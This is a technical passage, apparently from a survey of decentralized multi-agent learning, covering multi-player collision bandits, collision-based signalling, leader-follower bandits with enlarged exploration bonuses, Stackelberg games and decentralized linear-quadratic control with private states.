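The plane with a cut works for two agents and three channels. For $m$ agents and $A$ channels, Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020) replace it with a decision tree in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*. Each agent starts at the root with all channels undecided, sorts them by its own averages, and looks for a gap between neighbouring averages that is at least a certain fraction of the whole range. It splits the channels at that gap and continues with the part that contains channels both inside and outside the best $m$, until it has identified the best $m$.

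At each level, the agents use shared randomness to choose the required fraction, between 0 and $1/A$. Some gap is always large enough, because $A$ channels have at most $A-1$ gaps between them. If an agent finds a comparison too close to decide, it stops at that node and uses a provisional set of $m$ channels. If the agents' estimates are close enough, they all stop at the same node or neighbouring nodes.

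The agents also agree on which agent uses each channel at each node. If a channel is chosen at both a node and its parent, the same agent uses it at both, so agents at neighbouring nodes can't collide. Because a tree has no loops, the agents can fix these assignments from the root down without returning to a node with their roles swapped.

The regret is at most of order

$$mA^{11/2}\sqrt{T\log T},$$

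again with no collisions with probability at least $1-1/T$. The dependence on $T$ is nearly optimal, but going from three to ten channels multiplies the bound by about 750. A coordinator's bound of order $\sqrt{mAT}$ would rise by a factor of 1.8. *A survey on multi-player bandits* names this growth with the number of channels as a drawback of the method.

### What large gaps are worth without communication

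Liu and Sellke study $m$ agents who choose among channels without communicating. Agents who collide earn nothing but still see ordinary samples. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the $m$-th and $(m+1)$-th best channels. A single learner can guarantee regret of order $\log T/\Delta$ for every $\Delta$ at once, but Liu and Sellke show that these agents cannot.

They prove that every algorithm has a decreasing sequence of gaps $1=\Delta_0>\Delta_1>\dots>\Delta_J=T^{-1/2}$ that limits its performance. For $\Delta$ between $\Delta_{j+1}$ and $\Delta_j$, its worst regret over games with a gap of at least $\Delta$ is at least of order

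$$\frac{1}{\Delta_j\Delta_{j+1}\log T}.$$

Conversely, for any such sequence, some algorithm matches this up to logarithms and factors of $m$ and $A$. The table shows these rates for a million rounds without those factors. The last row gives the rate $1/\Delta$ for comparison.

| Chosen sequence | Gaps above 0.1 | Gaps from 0.01 to 0.1 | Gaps from 0.001 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
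| 1, 0.1, 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Agents that can communicate | up to 10 | up to 100 | up to 1,000 |

Agents can achieve low regret for gaps above 0.1 only by accepting ten times as much regret for smaller gaps. To exploit a large gap, they must use the best channels as soon as those channels appear clearly better. This leaves less room for random boundaries, so means with a small gap fall on a boundary more often. The meeting game above has the same tradeoff in reverse, since its random threshold helped at a tie and hurt at a gap of 0.05.

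### Collisions as messages

If agents can detect collisions, they can again achieve the rate $1/\Delta$ by colliding on purpose to communicate. Each agent still chooses from its own observations, but those observations now contain messages. Agents with visible actions can communicate similarly through deliberate deviations.

If agents are told when they collide, they can send one bit per round, with a collision meaning 1 and no collision meaning 0. The survey describes the DPE1 algorithm, in which one leader does all the exploring and the others use the channels that currently look best. The leader sends a message only when its set of best channels changes. When the channel means are the same for all agents and the gap is positive, the regret matches the coordinator's lower bound exactly in the leading $\log T$ term. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*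 (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces communication to order $\log\log T$ while keeping both team and individual regret near the optimum.

Signalling is slower if agents see only their rewards. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) distinguishes this case from the one where collisions are announced. An agent that receives nothing on a channel with mean $\mu$ needs about $\ln T/\mu$ rounds to be confident that another agent is there. If $T$ is one million, that is 69 rounds for $\mu=0.2$ and nearly 14,000 for $\mu=0.001$. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information*, Huang, Combes and Trinh (2021) have the agents first settle on one good channel and then send their messages there. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021) likewise uses the low reward of collisions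 to obtain logarithmic regret that depends on the gaps.

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Alatur, Levy and Krause, 2019) uses announced collisions to imitate a coordinator when an adversary chooses the losses. Only agent 1 keeps estimates, and it selects $m$ channels for each block of rounds. To assign a channel to a follower, agent 1 waits on that channel while the follower tries all channels in turn. The follower knows its channel when the two collide. Once every follower has a channel, all agents stay on their channels until the block ends.

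Longer blocks need fewer assignments but slow learning. With blocks of $B$ rounds, regret is of order $\sqrt{TB}+T/B$, ignoring the dependence on $m$ and $A$, so choosing $B=T^{1/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In one simulation with four agents and eight channels, two good channels failed during the run. Agents using this method adapted, while agents that had settled permanently after an initial sampling phase kept losing reward. Unlike a central coordinator, agent 1 learns only from its own channel, and the followers ignore their own data. Alatur and colleagues point out that the whole team depends on agent 1, and they suggest rotating the leader role.

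Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, reduced the regret rate to $\sqrt T$ for two agents with announced collisions. This bound holds only if the adversary fixes all losses in advance. An adversary that reacts to past choices can force regret of at least $T/32$ on two agents with three channels and no shared randomness. If one agent picks a channel with probability at least 3/4, the adversary makes that channel worthless. Otherwise both agents spread their choices so widely that they collide with probability at least 1/64, and both incur a loss when they do.

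Without announced collisions, Bubeck and colleagues reached only $T^{3/4}$ for two agents and $T^{1-1/(2m)}$ for $m$. They conjectured that two agents without shared randomness can't do better than $T^{2/3}$. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, disproves this with a strategy whose regret is at most of order

$$m^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}\,\log^2(AmT).$$

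An adversary can set rewards to zero for as long as it likes, so a receiver can't tell a collision from a channel whose reward is zero. Gan's agents therefore draw conclusions only from positive rewards. The sender computes a random parity bit of its message, joins the receiver's channel if the bit is 0 and stays away if it is 1. When the receiver gets a positive reward, it knows the bit was 1, and after enough such bits it can solve for the message.

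An adversary that blocks the message with zeros also lowers the benchmark's reward. If $g$ channels have positive rewards in a round, the message advances with probability at least $g/(8mA)$, while the team loses at most $g$. Each message therefore adds order $mA$ to the expected regret, up to logarithms, however long it takes. One agent explores in every round and the others rarely change channels, so the team needs only about $\sqrt{mT/A}$ reassignments. Multiplying the regret per message by the number of reassignments gives the rate above.

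The agents still need common random numbers, which they take from a public table. After the adversary has fixed the rewards, one agent secretly picks a row and communicates the row number to the others through its choice of channels. The adversary may know the whole table but not which row was picked. The regret bound is larger than a coordinator's regret, which is of order $\sqrt{mAT}$, by a factor of $m$ and logarithmic factors. Gan leaves open whether the factor $m$ is necessary.

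## One-way observation: a leader and a follower who learn separately

In the collision bandit, each radio has to avoid a channel without knowing where the other radio is. This is much easier if one radio moves first and the other can see its choice. Kao and colleagues call this arrangement a hierarchical information structure. In each round, the leader picks one of $A$ actions, the follower sees it and picks one of $B$ responses, and both receive the same reward, but the leader never sees the response. In their example of a wireless network, a primary user allocates its resources first, and a secondary user then chooses an allocation that interferes as little as possible. Regret compares the team's reward with that of the best of the $AB$ joint actions.

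The order of moves prevents the mismatches described in the previous sections. When two radios receive nothing unless they use the same channel, the follower joins the leader, so it doesn't matter which of two equally good channels the leader prefers. The agents therefore don't need shared estimates. The analysis even covers agents that receive separate rewards with the same mean.

### The leader's difficulty

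A low reward may mean that the leader's action was bad, or that the action was good and the follower responded badly. Suppose the mean rewards are as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's action 1** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Leader's action 2** | 0.5 | 0.4 |

While the follower tries both responses equally often, the leader receives 0.40 on average for action 1 and 0.45 for action 2. If the leader then commits to action 2, the follower will learn to give response 1, and the team will earn 0.5 per round from then on instead of 0.6. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) use these rewards for the leader and different ones for the follower in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*. They prove that both agents can have linear regret if the leader stops exploring before the follower does.

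The leader can't tell how good an action is until the follower has learned to respond to it, and the follower learns only in rounds where the leader plays that action. The leader must therefore keep playing actions that look bad long enough for the follower to learn to respond to them.

### A bonus for the follower's mistakes

Kao and colleagues let the follower run a separate bandit algorithm for each leader action. Let $\mu_a^*$ be the mean reward of action $a$ with its best response, and $n_a$ the number of rounds in which the leader has played $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the follower's algorithm must satisfy

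$$\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\left(\mu_a^*-\mu(a,b_t)\right)\le\sqrt{\kappa B\,n_a\,\iota},\qquad \iota=\ln\frac{T}{\delta},$$

for every action $a$ at all times, where $b_t$ is the response in round $t$ and $\kappa\ge1$ is a constant. UCB satisfies this condition, as do several algorithms designed for adversarial rewards.

The leader keeps only the average reward $\hat\mu_a$ of each of its own actions. In each round it plays the action with the highest index

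$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa B\,\iota}{n_a}}+c\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n_a}}.$$

The last term is the ordinary UCB bonus, which allows for random noise, where $c$ is a constant. The middle term is the bound on the follower's regret divided by $n_a$. It allows for the follower's average loss so far and makes the total bonus larger than usual by a factor of order $\sqrt B$.

The regret bound follows in five steps, provided that the noise and the follower's regret stay within their bounds.

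1. The average reward $\hat\mu_a$ is at most $c\sqrt{\iota/n_a}$ below the average of the means that the team actually played. That average is at most $\sqrt{\kappa B\iota/n_a}$ below $\mu_a^*$. The index of every action is therefore at least $\mu_a^*$.
2. The leader plays the action with the highest index, so the index of the chosen action $a_t$ is at least $\mu^*$, the mean of the best joint action.
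3. No response to $a_t$ has a mean above $\mu_{a_t}^*$, so $\hat\mu_{a_t}$ can exceed $\mu_{a_t}^*$ only through noise. Together with step 2, this gives
$$\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}^*\le\left(\sqrt{\kappa B}+2c\right)\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n_{a_t}}}.$$
4. Summing $1/\sqrt{n_{a_t}}$ over all rounds gives at most $2\sum_a\sqrt{n_a}\le2\sqrt{AT}$, apart from the first play of each action. The leader's choices therefore lose at most about $2(\sqrt{\kappa B}+2c)\sqrt{AT\iota}$.
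5. The follower's responses lose at most $\sum_a\sqrt{\kappa Bn_a\iota}\le\sqrt{\kappa ABT\iota}$.

Adding the two losses gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{ABT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

A coordinator that chooses among all $AB$ joint actions has regret of at least order $\sqrt{ABT}$ in the worst case, so learning separately adds at most a logarithmic factor. The leader needs only a limit on how much the follower's mistakes can have lowered the leader's averages, not a prediction of any particular response.

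### What goes wrong with the ordinary bonus

Suppose the leader chooses one of two frequency bands, and the follower then chooses one of 200 settings. In band 1, one setting always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. In band 2, every setting gives 0.5. The follower tries each setting in turn, and the good one comes last. Let $T$ be one million, $\delta=0.01$, $\kappa=1$ and $c=\sqrt2$.

If the leader uses only the ordinary bonus, its index for band 1 is $6.07/\sqrt n$ after $n$ rounds without reward. The index for band 2 is always above 0.5, so the leader abandons band 1 after fewer than 150 rounds. The follower never reaches the good setting, and the team's regret is about 500,000.

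With the enlarged bonus, the index for band 1 is still 4.7 after 199 unsuccessful rounds, and the follower finds the good setting after about 450 rounds in total. Afterwards, the leader still plays band 2 often because that band's bonus is also large, but it does so at most about 17,800 times over the whole run. If the follower runs UCB with a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_b}$ after trying setting $b$ in $n_b$ of $n$ rounds, the team's total regret is at most about 14,500.

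The ordinary bonus fails at step 1 of the proof because the index of band 1 drops below that band's true value. The bonus grows with $\ln T$, so a long enough run would correct the mistake. That run would have to last more than 600 million rounds, and every eight additional settings would multiply this number by about 2.7.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, had found the same problem in UCT, a search method that runs UCB at every node of a decision tree. The rewards at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns. UCT's regret is logarithmic in the long run, but it can take an enormous amount of time to reach this rate. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a larger bonus near the root, where more choices remain.

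### Logarithmic regret

With fixed gaps, the team can have logarithmic regret if the follower's algorithm has it too. Specifically, for each leader action $a$, the follower's regret must also be at most of order $\sum_b\ln(T/\delta)/(\mu_a^*-\mu(a,b))$, summed over the responses that are worse than the best one. The leader's rule stays the same. Kao and colleagues prove that regret is then at most of order

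$$\sum_{a:\,\mu_a^*<\mu^*}\frac{B\ln(T/\delta)}{\mu^*-\mu_a^*}+\sum_{a:\,\mu_a^*=\mu^*}\ \sum_{b:\,\mu(a,b)<\mu^*}\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{\mu^*-\mu(a,b)}.$$

The first sum covers the leader's suboptimal actions. The leader stops playing such an action $a$ once the bonus is small compared with the action's gap $\mu^*-\mu_a^*$, which takes order $B\ln(T/\delta)/(\mu^*-\mu_a^*)^2$ rounds. The factor $B$ comes from the enlarged bonus. The second sum covers the leader's optimal actions, where only the follower can make mistakes, and it matches a coordinator's bound.

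The first sum can be much larger than the coordinator's. Suppose one leader action has ten responses, the best of which is 0.1 below the optimum and the others 0.8 below. A coordinator quickly rules out the nine bad responses, and the inverse gaps in its bound add up to $1/0.1+9/0.8\approx21$. The leader's bound contains $10/0.1=100$, as if all ten responses were 0.1 below the optimum. Both bounds grow at the same rate in $T$, but this action contributes almost five times as much to the leader's.

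The theorem also resolved an open question about model selection, where a learner decides in each round which of several learning algorithms to run. Model selection is mathematically the same problem, with the selecting learner as the leader and each algorithm as the one the follower runs for one leader action. The best earlier gap-dependent bound was of order $\log^2T$.

### Several followers

Suppose one base station serves several phones. The base station acts first. Each phone observes that action and responds, and its reward depends only on the base station's action and its own response. The base station receives the average of the phones' rewards but does not observe their individual responses.

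If follower $i$ has $B_i$ responses, its average loss after $n_a$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\kappa B_i\iota/n_a}$. The average of $\sqrt{B_i}$ is at most $\sqrt B$, where $B$ is now the average number of responses per follower. The leader can therefore use the same formula as before, and the regret in average reward is again of order $\sqrt{ABT\ln(T/\delta)}$.

This bound doesn't grow with the number of followers. With five leader actions and ten followers that have four responses each, there are more than five million joint actions, but the bound depends only on $AB=20$. The improvement comes from the structure of the rewards, which lets each follower find its best response without regard to the others. A coordinator that knew about this structure could exploit it too. Kao and colleagues suggest the method for networks in which different kinds of devices join and leave, since the leader doesn't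 need to know the devices' algorithms.

### Longer chains of command

In a deeper hierarchy, $D$ agents with $A$ actions each act in a fixed order. Each agent sees all earlier actions in the round but no later ones. An agent's bonus must now allow for the mistakes of everyone after it, who together have $A^{D-d}$ possible sequences of actions when agent $d$ chooses. Kao and colleagues give agent $d$ a bonus of

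$$C_d\sqrt{\frac{A^{D-d}\ln(A^DT/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_d=6C_{d+1}+8,$$

after $n$ rounds with the same actions up to its own, starting from $C_D=2$ for the last agent. They state the regret as order $\sqrt{A^DDT\log(AT/\delta)}$ and call it near-optimal. A coordinator also faces $A^D$ joint actions, so it can't avoid the factor $\sqrt{A^D}$.

But the stated order leaves out the constants $C_d$, which grow exponentially with the depth $D$. With these constants included, the bound is about $3.6\times6^D\sqrt{A^DT\ln(A^DT/\delta)}$. For five agents with two actions each, it falls below $T$ only after about 900 billion rounds. The result is therefore near-optimal in $T$ for fixed $D$, but not in $D$ itself.

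For two actions per agent, Coquelin and Munos had already proved a bound that grows only like $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. For five agents and a million rounds, this bound is about 600 times smaller than that of Kao and colleagues. Their method was designed for a single search program, but each node's bonus depends only on its own visits, so agents in a hierarchy could use it too. However, the method is so cautious that even if one of the first agent's actions always led to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, that agent would still try both almost equally often for a time exponential in $D$.

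The ordinary bonus performs far worse in a deep hierarchy. Suppose 16 agents can each stop or pass. The team earns $15/16$ if the first agent stops, $14/16$ if the second does, and so on down to 0 for the last, but it earns 1 if everyone passes. An agent that sees low rewards after passing learns to stop, which leaves later agents little chance to learn that they should pass. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proof for this game and proves that UCT takes at least $e^{e^{25}}$ rounds, a number with more than 30 billion digits, to first receive the reward of 1.

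### Adding states

At each step of an episodic MDP, both agents see the state, the leader acts, the follower sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward and the next state. The value of the follower's response also depends on what the leader does later in the episode, which changes as the leader learns, so the follower no longer faces an ordinary bandit for each leader action. If each agent's bonus had to cover the other's later mistakes at every step, regret would contain a factor of $(AB)^{H/2}$, which is 1,024 for two actions per agent and 10 steps.

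Kao and colleagues avoid this by letting the follower plan for both agents. The follower estimates the transition probabilities and rewards of all joint actions and computes an optimistic table $Q^F(s,a,b)$ for the best joint policy. The leader may not follow that policy, so the follower waits for the leader's action $a$ and then plays the response $b$ that maximizes $Q^F(s,a,b)$. The leader runs the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues on its own actions, with a table $Q^L(s,a)$ and a bonus larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SB}$.

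The two tables are private estimates and generally differ, but the proof needs them to differ in one direction only. With high probability, the leader is always at least as optimistic as the follower:

$$Q^L(s,a)\ge\max_bQ^F(s,a,b).$$

If this failed, the leader might abandon an action that the follower still had reason to explore. It holds because the leader's bonus is larger and Q-learning lowers its estimates more slowly than the follower's planning does. Since $Q^F$ is never below the true optimal values,

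$$V^*(s)\le\max_{a,b}Q^F(s,a,b)\le\max_aQ^L(s,a).$$

The leader's loss at each step is then at most the amount by which its table overestimates the chosen action's value. The follower's loss is at most its own overestimate, which depends on the overestimates at the next step, where the leader's table is again higher. The proof can therefore use the leader's table to bound both losses.

Over $K$ episodes, the resulting regret is at most of order

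$$\sqrt{H^7S^2ABK},$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. The lower bound is of order $\sqrt{H^2SABK}$. The two agree in $A$, $B$ and $K$, but differ by a factor of $\sqrt{H^5S}$, which is 1,000 for 10 states and 10 steps. With constants and logarithms set to 1 and two actions per agent, the upper bound becomes smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 40 million episodes.

The factor $\sqrt{H^5S}$ has four sources:

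- **A factor of $\sqrt H$** comes from the lower bound's assumption of fixed transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't exploit.
- **A factor of $H$** comes from the simple form of Q-learning, which has the same excess for a single agent.
- **Another factor of $H$** arises because the proof bounds the loss at each step by the overestimates for the rest of the episode, and then adds up all $H$ steps.
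- **A factor of $\sqrt S$** comes from comparing two tables that both change with the data. Jin and colleagues compare their estimates with the fixed optimal values. Kao and colleagues need a noise bound that holds for all possible value functions at once, and the number of these grows exponentially with $S$.

Kao and colleagues don't know whether the factor $\sqrt S$ is necessary, and no lower bound shows that separate learners need the extra factor of $H$. Agents that agree to replicate a coordinator avoid both factors. For example, the mQ-learning bound of Xu and colleagues for two agents is of order $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H\sqrt S$.

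No later work appears to have improved the leader-follower bound for MDPs. Research since 2021 has mostly changed the problem.

### Expert followers and conflicting interests

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower that already knows the best response to every leader action. In a bandit with finitely many actions, this makes learning easier because each leader action has a fixed mean reward. But when actions are continuous, the follower's best responses can hide information that the leader needs. For example, if a human driver always evades a self-driving car, the car's dangerous manoeuvres seem as good as safe ones.

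In their construction, the leader picks a vector $a$ of length at most 1, and the follower picks a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The mean reward is

$$(1-b)\,\theta\cdot a+b\,(1-\Delta),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector and $\Delta$ is between 0 and 1. The best response is $b=1$ unless $a$ already points almost in the direction of $\theta$. The leader therefore receives a mean reward of $1-\Delta$ nearly everywhere and has to search for $\theta$ blindly. With $d$ features, regret is at least of order $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ for $d=10$. A coordinator could set $b=0$ and learn about $\theta$ from every action, with regret of order $d\sqrt T$. Here the follower causes the extra regret by always choosing what is best for the current round. A follower that sometimes chose $b=0$ to help the leader learn might avoid it.

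The leader in this construction sees the follower's responses but learns almost nothing from them. But in games where the leader can learn the best action by imitating the expert, Zhao and colleagues obtain regret of order $\log^2T$ when the leader sees the responses and $\sqrt T$ when it doesn't.

Donahue and colleagues keep the hidden responses but give the two agents different rewards. Each agent's benchmark is its own reward when the leader makes its best choice and the follower responds optimally. At least one agent then has linear regret in the worst case, even if a single learner controls both actions and sees both rewards. The conflict of interests causes this regret, because tiny differences in the follower's rewards can lead to very different outcomes for the leader.

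The enlarged bonus still works if the agents at least agree on which outcomes differ substantially. Suppose the difference between any two outcomes for one agent is at most $L$ times the difference for the other. The leader then multiplies by $L$ the part of its bonus that covers the follower's mistakes. Its regret is of order $L\sqrt{ABT\log T}$, and the follower's is of order $L^2\sqrt{ABT\log T}$. Common rewards are the case $L=1$, which gives the rate of Kao and colleagues.

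More recent papers also study agents with separate interests. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025) arranges learners in a tree, lets agents pay those below them to cooperate, and proves a lower bound on an agent's regret that depends on how fast the agent below learns. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers several followers who always choose the best response for themselves. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. The leader's regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write those payoffs down if it sees only the responses, but regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible if it also learns the follower's type after each round.

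### Compared with replicating a coordinator

The agents in a hierarchical bandit could also replicate a coordinator through the common information approach, with the same regret rate as learning separately. Learning separately needs much less preparation, since the agents share no random seeds or tie-breaking rules and neither simulates the other. The leader stores $A$ averages instead of $AB$, and a single misread reward only shifts one average slightly.

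The follower can also choose its own algorithm, even a poor one. If its regret after $n$ rounds with a given leader action is of order $n^{2/3}$, the leader uses a bonus of order $n^{-1/3}$, and the team's regret is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring the dependence on $B$. The proof for MDPs doesn't allow this choice, because it depends on the particular algorithms of both agents. Kao and colleagues leave open whether the leader could work with any good follower in MDPs.

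The agents still have to know who moves first, and the follower must see the leader's action before it responds. The leader also needs a valid bound on the follower's regret. If its value of $\kappa$ is too small, the leader may abandon a good action too early, as in the example with 200 settings. If $\kappa$ is too large, the leader explores longer than necessary, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt\kappa$. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) proves that near-optimal regret in the equivalent problem of model selection requires knowing such a bound in advance.

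## Private states: when no independent learner can have sublinear regret

In the team problems so far, all agents saw the same state, even when they couldn't see one another's actions. Now suppose two trucks drive in a convoy and each measures only its own position, while the cost depends on the distance between them. Each truck knows the cost formula but doesn't observe the cost's value, so it can't use that value to work out where the other truck is.

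### Two systems and one cost

Asghari and colleagues study this problem for linear systems. Agent $n$, which is 1 or 2, controls a state $x^n_t$ through its action $u^n_t$:

$$x^n_{t+1}=A^nx^n_t+B^nu^n_t+w^n_t.$$

States and actions are vectors of real numbers, $A^n$ and $B^n$ are fixed matrices, and $w^n_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each component. Neither system influences the other. The agents interact only through the cost

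$$c(x_t,u_t)=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t,$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ stack the states and actions of both agents. For example, $(x^1-x^2)^2+(u^1)^2+(u^2)^2$ penalizes distance and effort. The agents know $Q$ and $R$, but one or both systems' matrices may be unknown.

Without communication, each agent sees only its own states and actions. The benchmark is again the best decentralized control with known dynamics, and $J$ is its long-run average cost. Team regret is the sum of $c(x_t,u_t)-J$ over $T$ steps.

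### Two cases that look the same to one agent

Asghari and colleagues prove that no learning rule has sublinear regret on all such problems. Their example has no noise. Agent 1 sets its next state directly, so $x^1_{t+1}=u^1_t$. Agent 2's state follows $x^2_{t+1}=a\,x^2_t$ with an unknown $a$ between $-1$ and 1, whatever agent 2 does. Both states start at 1, and the cost is

$$(x^1_t-x^2_t)^2+(u^1_t-0.5u^2_t)^2.$$

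Agents that know $a$ have zero cost, because agent 1 can match agent 2's state exactly.

An agent 1 that doesn't know $a$ sees only the consequences of its own actions. Compare $a=0$ with $a=\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ just below 1. At time $t$, agent 1's state should be 0 in the first case and $\alpha^t$ in the second, but its observations are identical, so its state $x$ is the same in both. The average loss over the two cases is then

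$$\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(x-\alpha^t)^2\ge\tfrac14\alpha^{2t},$$

with equality if agent 1 compromises at $\alpha^t/2$. In at least one case, total regret is at least the sum of these bounds:

| $\alpha$ | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 108 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.99999 | 247 | 10,800 | 12,500 |
| Limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1 | 250 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

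Agent 2 can determine $a$ after one step but can't communicate it. A coordinator can also determine $a$ and act on it. If the coordinator sets both agents' first actions to zero, its total regret is less than 1 for every $a$.

The impossibility result depends on the agents not observing the cost. If they observed it, both could play zero for the first two steps, and the cost after the first step would be $a^2$, which gives the magnitude of $a$. One more test would give its sign.

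The last row of the table grows in proportion to $T$, but each row above it levels off. For a fixed $a$, agents that always play zero have a total cost of $a^2/(1-a^2)$, or about 499 for $a=0.999$. The example therefore shows that for any number of steps $T$, some system causes regret of about $T/4$, but it doesn't give a single system on which regret keeps growing linearly.

### What noise changes

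The example also falls outside Asghari and colleagues' model, which has noise and requires every nonzero combination of actions to have a positive cost. The example has no noise, and nonzero actions with $u^1=0.5u^2$ have zero cost. The proof fails if the noise is added, because the long-run variance of agent 2's state, and with it $J$, grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1. Agents that play zero then have negative regret over a fixed number of steps.

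With noise and no links, independent learners can do well on a given system. If both states start at zero, they are independent with mean zero under the best control, so terms such as $-2x^1x^2$ average to zero and $J$ splits into a separate cost for each agent. Each agent's best control depends only on its own system, which it can learn from its own states. *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* gives the regret of one agent learning alone as order $\sqrt{d_xd_u^2T}$, where the state has $d_x$ components and the action has $d_u$.

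That 2024 paper considers agents with separate costs, but the split of $J$ lets the same kind of learner work here. If each agent's learner treats positive and negative states alike, the coupling terms also vanish on average during learning, and expected team regret is the sum of two single-agent regrets. Asghari and colleagues' conclusion that learning is impossible without communication is therefore too broad.

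### A link in the wrong direction

Regret can be linear on a fixed system when agent 1 sends its state to agent 2 but hears nothing back. Suppose a random load $p$ with mean 0 and variance 1 arrives in every step. Agent 1 sees the load and reports it to agent 2, and both try to offset it. The cost is

$$(p+u^1+b\,u^2+\text{noise})^2+(u^1)^2+(u^2)^2,$$

where $b$ is either 0 or 1. This fits the model with noise: agent 1's state holds the new load and the sum of the last load, its own last action and noise, while agent 2's state is $b\,u^2$ plus noise. Only agent 2's state depends on $b$, and agent 1 never sees it.

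If $b=0$, agent 2 can't help, and the best actions are $u^1=-p/2$ and $u^2=0$. If $b=1$, both agents should play $-p/3$. Agent 1 has to use the same rule in both cases. Even if agent 2 always responds perfectly, the average loss over the two cases is at least $1/84$, or about 0.012 per step. After a million steps, expected regret is at least about 11,900 for one of the two values of $b$. The lower bound grows linearly in $T$ because the two systems don't change with $T$.

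Without the link, the problem disappears. Agent 2 no longer knows the load, so it should play zero whatever $b$ is, and agent 1 should play $-p/2$. The average cost is then 2.5, including 2 from noise. With the link and $b=1$, informed agents can lower the average cost to 2.33, but agent 1 can't reach that benchmark because it doesn't know whether to count on agent 2's help.

Asghari and colleagues extend their impossibility result to any number of agents. If system $n$ is unknown and some agent $m$ receives no communication from agent $n$, every learning rule has worst-case regret of order $T$. A third agent that hears from $n$ could try to relay the information by changing its own state, which $m$ may see. The worst case therefore has to include systems in which the other agents can't control their states.

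### One link and a shared auxiliary problem

Now let system 1 be unknown and system 2 known, with agent 1 sending its state to agent 2. Both agents then see the evidence about system 1, although agent 2's state remains private.

The agents coordinate through a common estimate $\hat x^2_t$ of agent 2's state. It starts at the known initial state and follows the known dynamics of system 2 without the noise. Together with $x^1_t$, it forms the state of an auxiliary single-agent problem,

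$$z_t=(x^1_t,\hat x^2_t),$$

which both agents can compute. This applies the common information approach to learning. In each step, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent feeds $z_t$ to its own copy of a single-agent learner, which returns an estimate of system 1's matrices.
2. Each uses this estimate and the known matrices of system 2 to compute the best joint action $v_t=Gz_t$ for the auxiliary problem, where $G$ is a matrix of control gains.
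3. Agent 1 plays its part of $v_t$. Agent 2 plays its part plus a private correction $L(x^2_t-\hat x^2_t)$. The gain $L$ depends only on system 2, so agent 2 can compute it in advance.
4. Both agents observe $x^1_{t+1}$ and update $\hat x^2$ using agent 2's part of $v_t$, without the correction.

Suppose system 2 is $x^2_{t+1}=x^2_t+u^2_t+w^2_t$ and its own part of the cost is $(x^2)^2+(u^2)^2$. Then $L\approx-0.618$. If the common estimate is 2.0 and the actual state is 2.5, agent 2 subtracts about 0.31 from the action that both agents computed. Agent 1 doesn't need to know about this correction, because it affects only the difference between agent 2's actual and estimated states.

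The two learners need the same tie-breaking rules and random seed, just as agents do when they copy a coordinator. Agent 2 reconstructs agent 1's hidden action from its own copy of the learner, so with a different seed it could attribute the next state to an action agent 1 never took.

### Where the extra $\sqrt T$ comes from

Let $e_t=x^2_t-\hat x^2_t$ be the private error. The actual state is $z_t$ plus this error in agent 2's part, and the actual action is $v_t$ plus $Le_t$ in agent 2's part. Substituting both into the cost gives

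$$c(x_t,u_t)=c(z_t,v_t)+e_t^\top De_t+\text{cross terms},\qquad D=Q^{22}+L^\top R^{22}L,$$

where $Q^{22}$ and $R^{22}$ are the parts of the cost matrices that involve only agent 2.

The error follows $e_{t+1}=(A^2+B^2L)e_t+w^2_t$. It doesn't depend on the estimate of system 1, so agent 2 controls it as well during learning as it would with full knowledge. If $\Sigma$ is the long-run covariance of the error, the benchmark is

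$$J=J_{\text{aux}}+\operatorname{tr}(D\Sigma),$$

with $J_{\text{aux}}$ the best average cost of the auxiliary problem. Subtracting $J$ from the cost and summing over time gives

$$R(T)=R_{\text{aux}}(T)+\sum_t\left[e_t^\top De_t-\operatorname{tr}(D\Sigma)\right]+\text{cross terms}.$$

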